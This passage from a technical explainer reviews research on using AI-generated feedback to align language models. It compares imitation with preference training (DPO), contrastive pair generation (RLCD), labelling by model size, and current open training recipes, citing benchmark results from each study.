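A developer with access to a strong labeller could instead ask it to write responses and train the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this often works as well as RLAIF. Open chat models of the time typically learned first from example responses by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the second stage to the switch to a stronger model rather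 than to the use of preferences.

They took one set of user prompts and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and trained each in three ways:

- imitation of GPT-3.5's responses to all the prompts
- imitation of GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest with labels from GPT-4
- imitation of GPT-4's responses to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. DPO with GPT-4's labels usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses alone, though not for Llama 7B. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone did as well or better for every base model. When the first stage also used GPT-4's responses, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

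Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions. The teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training multiplies the probability of each action by e^(reward / 0.1), so it can only reweight actions the student already takes. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 across the percentiles, and the student takes one 40th-percentile action with probability 0.05 and one 80th-percentile action with probability 0.0001. Training raises the probability of the second action relative to the first by a factor of e^4, or about 55, but the second is still about a ninth as likely. Imitating the teacher moves the student directly to the teacher's actions.

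The evaluation may have favoured imitation, however, because a policy that imitates GPT-4 also picks up its style, and GPT-4 may prefer text that resembles its own. No human evaluators took part, so the size of this effect is unknown. The researchers had expected the evaluation to favour the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, since GPT-4 also judged the results.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show that the objection doesn't always apply. A labeller the same size as the policy still improved it, and for helpful dialogue the labeller was the starting policy itself, so the gain can't have come from a stronger model. The summary experiments do fit part of the argument, because their starting policy had learned to imitate summaries by Reddit users, which were weak examples. Evaluators preferred the finished policies' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79 to 80% of the time.

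The objection applies less to human labels, as Sharma and colleagues point out. People may recognise a good detailed answer even when they lack the time or knowledge to write one, while a language model can write an answer about as easily as it can compare two. Imitation also requires a better model, which a developer training the strongest model available doesn't have. That developer can only use preferences, checkable rewards or human writing to improve the model further.

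### Building the label into the pair

Labelling is hardest when two responses are nearly equal, which is common when both come from the same policy and prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants help spreading an ugly claim about someone. Both replies give unethical advice, but the labeller preferred one with a probability of 0.58, a wider margin than on most of its pairs.

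Their method changes how the pair of replies is generated. A model writes one reply with a short note in its prompt asking for a harmless response, and the other with a note asking for a harmful one. The first reply automatically gets the label "better", and no model compares the two. The prompts have to be nearly identical otherwise, or the reward model might learn an irrelevant difference between the replies.

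Yang and colleagues produced the training pairs with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, and always trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. People then compared the results with those of ordinary AI labelling on a scale where 4.5 is a tie. The score for labels built into the pairs is listed first.

| Model that produced the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
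| 7B | 5.62 v 3.38 | 5.88 v 3.12 | 5.97 v 3.03 |
| 30B | 4.71 v 4.29 | 4.51 v 4.49 | 4.76 v 4.24 |

To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers kept the contrasting pairs but had the same model relabel them by comparing the replies. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels on 86% of harmlessness prompts and 89% of story outlines. With the 30B model, it did so on 55% and 36%, so the new labels were better for outlines. Bad labels can clearly ruin a policy, and a model too weak to compare two replies may still be able to write a good one and a bad one on request. The original labels were hard and the new ones were soft, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

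The harmlessness reward models give another reason not to rely on agreement with human labels. The one trained on ordinary labels from the 30B model matched human labels on 45.7% of pairs, which is below chance, but the policy trained with it was reasonably good at avoiding harmful replies. The 7B version matched on 35.6%, and its policy was poor. Yang and colleagues note that the human labels may also contain errors or biases.

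### Labelling by model size

A simpler method needs no special prompts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two models answer each prompt and always labelled the larger model's response as better. They compared this method with Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Tülu 3 collects responses to 271,000 prompts from many strong models, has GPT-4o score them, and pairs each prompt's highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one for DPO. The GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000, or under 4 cents per prompt.

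Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting policy, but took the preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Neither Qwen model is clearly stronger than the policy.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2 |
| Tülu 3's data | 63.0 |
| 3B over 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

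The last two rows are a controlled test of the labels. GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of pairs, yet the two policies' average scores are half a point apart. Some individual scores differed more. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on a truthfulness test, 62.4 against 57.7, and lower on mathematics, 40.6 against 42.6. The policies also differed on everyday requests in AlpacaEval 2. The choice of labels therefore affected the policy's particular strengths more than its overall performance. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and coding, and people might notice differences in tone that these tests don't measure.

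Training on pairs of weak responses works because the loss depends on the difference between them. Geng and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier. Write a for how well a model's parameters line up with the correct ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The useful part of the training signal is

(a of the better teacher − a of the worse teacher) × (1 − (a of the student)²)

With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.7, the first term is 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.10, which is positive even though the student is better than both teachers. A second term measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors, and training helps only if the first term is larger. For randomly chosen teachers with many parameters, the second term is usually small. Real language models share many errors, so the proof doesn't guarantee success for them.

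In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, every label was correct, but DPO still produced absurd responses because the labels gave the direction of improvement and not where to stop. The researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model wrote 5.9 on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

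The choice of response pairs also mattered. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, a larger quality gap between the two responses led to a better policy until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Beyond that, it made little difference. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 14B or 32B model left the policy worse than before training. The researchers suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were much better than the policy's own.

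Preference training with responses from the 3B model also improved the policy more than imitating even the 72B model did. The policy had already imitated strong models' responses in an earlier stage, so it had less to gain from further imitation. But Sharma and colleagues found that preference training added almost nothing after such a stage, whereas here it added 6 points. Their conclusion evidently depends on the models, prompts and tests involved.

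### Current open recipes

Geng and colleagues describe AI scoring of responses from strong models as the standard method in open projects. The OLMo 2 models use nearly the same procedure as Tülu 3, and labelling by model size matched OLMo 2's dataset too, with an average score of 55.0 against 54.8. At $1 per human label, one label for each of Tülu 3's prompts would cost $271,000, so without AI labels most open projects would have to use a much smaller dataset.

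Later recipes put more effort into choosing the pairs or guiding the labeller. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which two responses to pair, using the same base model and AI judge throughout. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward-model recipe in which people label a core set of pairs. For each new pair, the system retrieves similar human-labelled pairs and puts them in the prompt as exemplars. Several strong models then judge the new pair repeatedly, and the system combines their verdicts. Retrieved exemplars could help where fixed ones did not, because they show how people decided similar cases.

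Many recent comparisons also use AI models in place of human evaluators or annotators, which makes them weaker evidence about what people prefer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* uses a strong language model's verdicts as the "human" labels in its test on writing text with a positive sentiment, and simulates an AI labeller by flipping 40% of the true labels. Random flips are the easiest kind of error for a reward model to average out, so success on this test is little evidence of success with labellers that have a consistent bias.

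*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small check with human annotators. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained policy to the base policy in 63.3% of comparisons, preferred the base policy in 13.3% and declared the rest ties. Human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the base policy in 8.7%. They declared more ties than the AI judges did (about 41% compared with 23%). Excluding ties, the humans favoured the trained policy about 85% of the time and the AI judges about 83%. The annotators were not experts, and the researchers treat the result as a diagnostic check rather than a definitive evaluation.
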